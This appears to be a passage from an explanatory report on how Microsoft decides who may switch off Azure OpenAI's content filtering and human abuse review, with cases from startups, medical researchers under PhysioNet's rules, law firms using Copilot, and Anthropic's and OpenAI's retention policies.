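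The second applicant, Bell (2026, *Azure OpenAI API*), runs a startup that handles sensitive data and had already loosened its filters to "high only". When the filter blocked a prompt that seemed harmless, the company removed every passage that anyone could misread, but the filter blocked it again. The company then applied for modified content filtering. Microsoft refused, giving the reason as "Unmanaged", so more detail in the application might not have helped. Bell had been building the product for a year and called the refusal "a serious blocker".

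Microsoft's one-word reason for the refusal concerned the startup's status as a customer, not how it planned to use the model. Bell first posted about the blocked prompt on 30 April and reported the refusal on 3 May. If he applied between those dates, Microsoft decided within three days and may not have assessed the planned use.

These two customers' accounts can't show how often Microsoft refuses. Customers who get approval have little reason to post on a support forum. Microsoft's eligibility page gives no figures for applications or approvals.

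Bell's company can apply again, and Microsoft recommends that applicants who do so add information about their use and business. It could also try one of the partners' models in Foundry, where switching off the filter doesn't seem to need approval.

### How Microsoft's reasons have changed

Microsoft originally emphasised how risky a customer's use was. In February 2023, kaz (2023) wrote in *How to opt out the logging and human review process* that Japan's privacy law required an exemption from human review, and asked what Microsoft meant by a "low-risk use case". A Microsoft employee replied that the company wanted to "strike a balance between regulatory / privacy needs and abuse prevention" and linked to the form, but didn't define low risk.

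A moderator explained the exemption more fully in August 2024, replying to Jeong (2024) in *How can I opt out of human review for my data*. The moderator said it gave "trusted customers with low-risk scenarios" the privacy they needed, while Microsoft could offer the models to everyone else with less risk of abuse. A month earlier, Microsoft had also limited both permissions to customers and partners with account teams and restricted the uses it would accept.

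By April 2026, Microsoft was describing modified abuse monitoring as an option for customers with "highly sensitive or highly confidential data" and for customers who "don't want or don't have the right" to let Microsoft store their prompts and have people review them. This description doesn't mention low-risk uses. Microsoft may still consider risk, since applicants have to choose a use from its list, but it no longer presents low risk as the main test.

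The sensitivity of a customer's data is separate from the risk of misuse. A hospital summarising patients' records has very sensitive data and a use that few people would call dangerous. A company that studies extremist forums might have less sensitive data, but its prompts would look much more like misuse. The 2023 test favoured the hospital on both sensitivity and risk. Under the 2026 description, either organisation could have a good reason to apply, but neither could expect approval without an account team or a place in a programme.

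### Stricter criteria for advanced models

Microsoft also warned in April 2026, and again in June, that "some advanced models" may have stricter criteria for turning off abuse monitoring. It hasn't named the models or the criteria. It seems to have added this warning after July 2025.

Microsoft first released GPT-6 Astra only through a Limited Access programme, but Sweetman and Moneypenny didn't mention any special conditions for abuse monitoring when they announced it. Limiting who can use a model is different from limiting who can use it without human review. A customer with an existing approval should ask Microsoft whether it covers a new model before sending that model confidential files.

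Anthropic has been more specific about one of its own models. When Claude Fable 5 was added to the programming assistant GitHub Copilot in June 2026, GitHub told customers that Anthropic would keep prompts and outputs for up to 30 days to run classifiers that detect abuse (GitHub, 2026). The other Claude models in GitHub Copilot stayed under zero data retention. Anthropic keeps flagged content for up to two years and the classifiers' scores for up to seven, according to IntuitionLabs' *Zero Data Retention for Copilot and Azure OpenAI*, a September 2026 guide from a consultancy in Anthropic's partner network.

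Microsoft, which owns GitHub, restricted its own employees' use of Claude Fable 5 because of the retention policy while selling the model to customers, according to Free Press Journal's *Microsoft tells employees to avoid Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 over data retention*, which credited The Verge. TechRepublic's *Microsoft Restricts Claude Fable 5 Access Amid AI Safety Review* linked the decision to the proprietary code and confidential records that a company like Microsoft holds.

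Like many of its Azure customers, Microsoft had confidential material and a supplier that insisted on keeping copies. Its reaction suggests that those customers' worries are reasonable. But Anthropic's policy also supports the case for stricter rules, because a second company had decided it couldn't properly monitor its most capable public model without keeping the prompts.

### Hospital records

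The rules affect people with a legal duty of confidentiality, such as researchers approved to use medical data from the website PhysioNet. To get its MIMIC collections, which contain hospital records and chest X-rays, they must sign an agreement not to share the data with third parties, including online AI services.

PhysioNet's *Responsible use of MIMIC data with online services like GPT* (2023) listed Azure OpenAI as an acceptable way to use GPT models, provided that researchers opted out of human review. It gave them two reasons to cite when opting out: that the data was sensitive and harmful output or misuse was unlikely, and that they had no right to let Microsoft process the data for abuse detection.

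The first reason matched Microsoft's test at the time almost exactly. The second no longer matches what Microsoft offers, because automated review can continue after approval.

In 2024, Jeong asked whether the form was enough to comply with PhysioNet's agreement for these same records. The moderator answered "Yes", adding that applicants had to meet Microsoft's eligibility criteria, but didn't mention that Microsoft was then accepting only customers with account teams. A researcher could easily have taken the reply to mean that filling in the form would be enough.

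PhysioNet has since become more cautious. Its *Use of MIMIC Data with Large Language Models and Online Services* (September 2025) requires zero data retention and strongly recommends running models locally. Researchers who use a cloud service must check that it doesn't keep the data, train on it or let people review it. PhysioNet no longer recommends any particular service, and warns that even services offering zero retention may not meet its requirements because of internal logging or caching.

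Azure OpenAI with modified abuse monitoring might meet these requirements if the researcher also avoids the optional features that store data. However, PhysioNet tells researchers not to use a service if they can't fully verify how it handles data, and the "ContentLogging" check doesn't fully verify this. A strict reading of the rule would exclude Azure and probably most other cloud services.

A university with a Microsoft account team may get approval and can then decide how strictly to read the rule. A small research group with its own pay-as-you-go account probably isn't eligible, even for the same analysis of the same records. Its only realistic option may be to run a model locally, as PhysioNet advises.

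### Copilot's exemption

In March 2024, eDiscovery Today's *Microsoft Employees Might Review Your Azure AI Prompts and Responses* reported an early objection to human review from Casey Flaherty, a legal-technology commentator. Flaherty had assumed that trusting Microsoft with AI was the same as trusting it with cloud storage, but concluded that he was wrong. He found that only managed customers could opt out of human review, and that Microsoft wasn't accepting requests to become one.

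Flaherty also pointed out that Microsoft had exempted one of its own products, Microsoft 365 Copilot. This AI assistant works with a customer's emails, documents and meetings, and it ran on Azure OpenAI. In a 2024 description, Microsoft confirmed that Copilot had "opted out" of Azure OpenAI's abuse moderation, including human review. Microsoft instead monitored Copilot for abuse in real time, without standing access to customers' data.

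There are reasons to treat Copilot and Azure OpenAI differently. Microsoft designs Copilot and decides what it can do, while an Azure OpenAI customer can build almost anything and loosen the filter. Copilot also stores each user's prompts and answers in the customer's Microsoft 365 account, where administrators can search them, so the customer can investigate misuse even if Microsoft's reviewers never see the text.

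These differences justify some extra caution about Azure OpenAI, but they don't explain why only customers with an account team should be eligible for the exemption. Suppose a two-partner law firm wants to summarise confidential witness statements. Under the 2024 arrangements, it could do so in Copilot without human review by Microsoft. If it built a tool to do this on Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's employees might read any statements that the system flagged, and the firm couldn't get an exemption without an account team. Microsoft could handle the statements just as confidentially in either case.

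Copilot's handling of requests has changed since Flaherty wrote. In July, Microsoft announced that some Copilot requests could go to models that OpenAI operates (*OpenAI models will soon be available as a subprocessor*, 2026). Microsoft planned to turn this on automatically for eligible customers on 24 July unless their administrators refused. According to the analyst firm Directions on Microsoft (2026), OpenAI's infrastructure could now handle those requests, but Azure OpenAI remained the default. Opting out of Azure OpenAI's human review doesn't determine how OpenAI monitors requests on its own systems. A firm that chose Copilot for confidentiality should check this setting and its terms.

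Microsoft has also started to let customers adjust Copilot's filter. In May 2026, it described new settings for harmful content in Copilot Chat, which it said were important in work such as investigations, law enforcement, legal review and social work. Some protections, such as those for biosecurity and copyright, always stay on. Microsoft evidently accepts that lawyers may need an AI model to process violent or sexual material, and a law firm would apply for modified content filtering on Azure for the same reason.

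### What Microsoft loses when it keeps no prompts

Microsoft has good reason to be careful about who gets modified abuse monitoring, because automated review can check a prompt as it arrives, but some misuse becomes clear only later. For example, the police might ask about a fraud that began with hundreds of polite emails, none of them individually suspicious. Microsoft could look for a pattern if it still had the prompts. Otherwise, it would depend on whatever records the customer kept, which a customer involved in the fraud could delete or alter.

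An honest customer can also lose control of its account. In January 2025, Microsoft announced a lawsuit against people it accused of using customers' stolen credentials to generate harmful content with Azure OpenAI. An intruder would benefit from any approval the customer had, even though Microsoft never vetted the intruder.

The account-team requirement helps with some of this. Microsoft knows who its managed customers are and whom to call when something looks wrong, and a large company has a valuable contract to lose. Vetting every startup that applies would also take a lot of work. Microsoft doesn't give these reasons, but they would explain why it relies on existing relationships to simplify vetting.

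The requirement is a crude shortcut, though. Stolen credentials from a bank are at least as useful to an intruder as those from a startup, so it doesn't address the risk that the lawsuit illustrates. It also has little to do with how badly a customer needs confidentiality, since a small clinic's records are as private as a large hospital's.

The argument about lost evidence is weaker for the content filter, because Microsoft could have approved Bell's application and still stored his company's flagged prompts for employees to review. With the filter off, the model might produce something harmful before anyone notices. That is a reason to ask what the startup does and who sees the output, but Bell's account gives no sign that Microsoft asked. Strict approval rules are easiest to justify for customers who want both permissions, because Microsoft would then neither block harmful content with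 the filter nor have a copy for its reviewers to examine afterwards.

Customers who move to OpenAI's own API will find a similar approval requirement. According to Deepak Gupta's September 2026 online profile of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI keeps abuse monitoring logs for 30 days and offers zero data retention only to eligible customers it has approved in advance. IntuitionLabs describes two levels of exemption at OpenAI, called modified abuse monitoring and zero data retention. A company that Microsoft has turned down could still try OpenAI, which decides eligibility itself, but it would have to apply again and trust OpenAI's staff, rather than Microsoft's, with its prompts.
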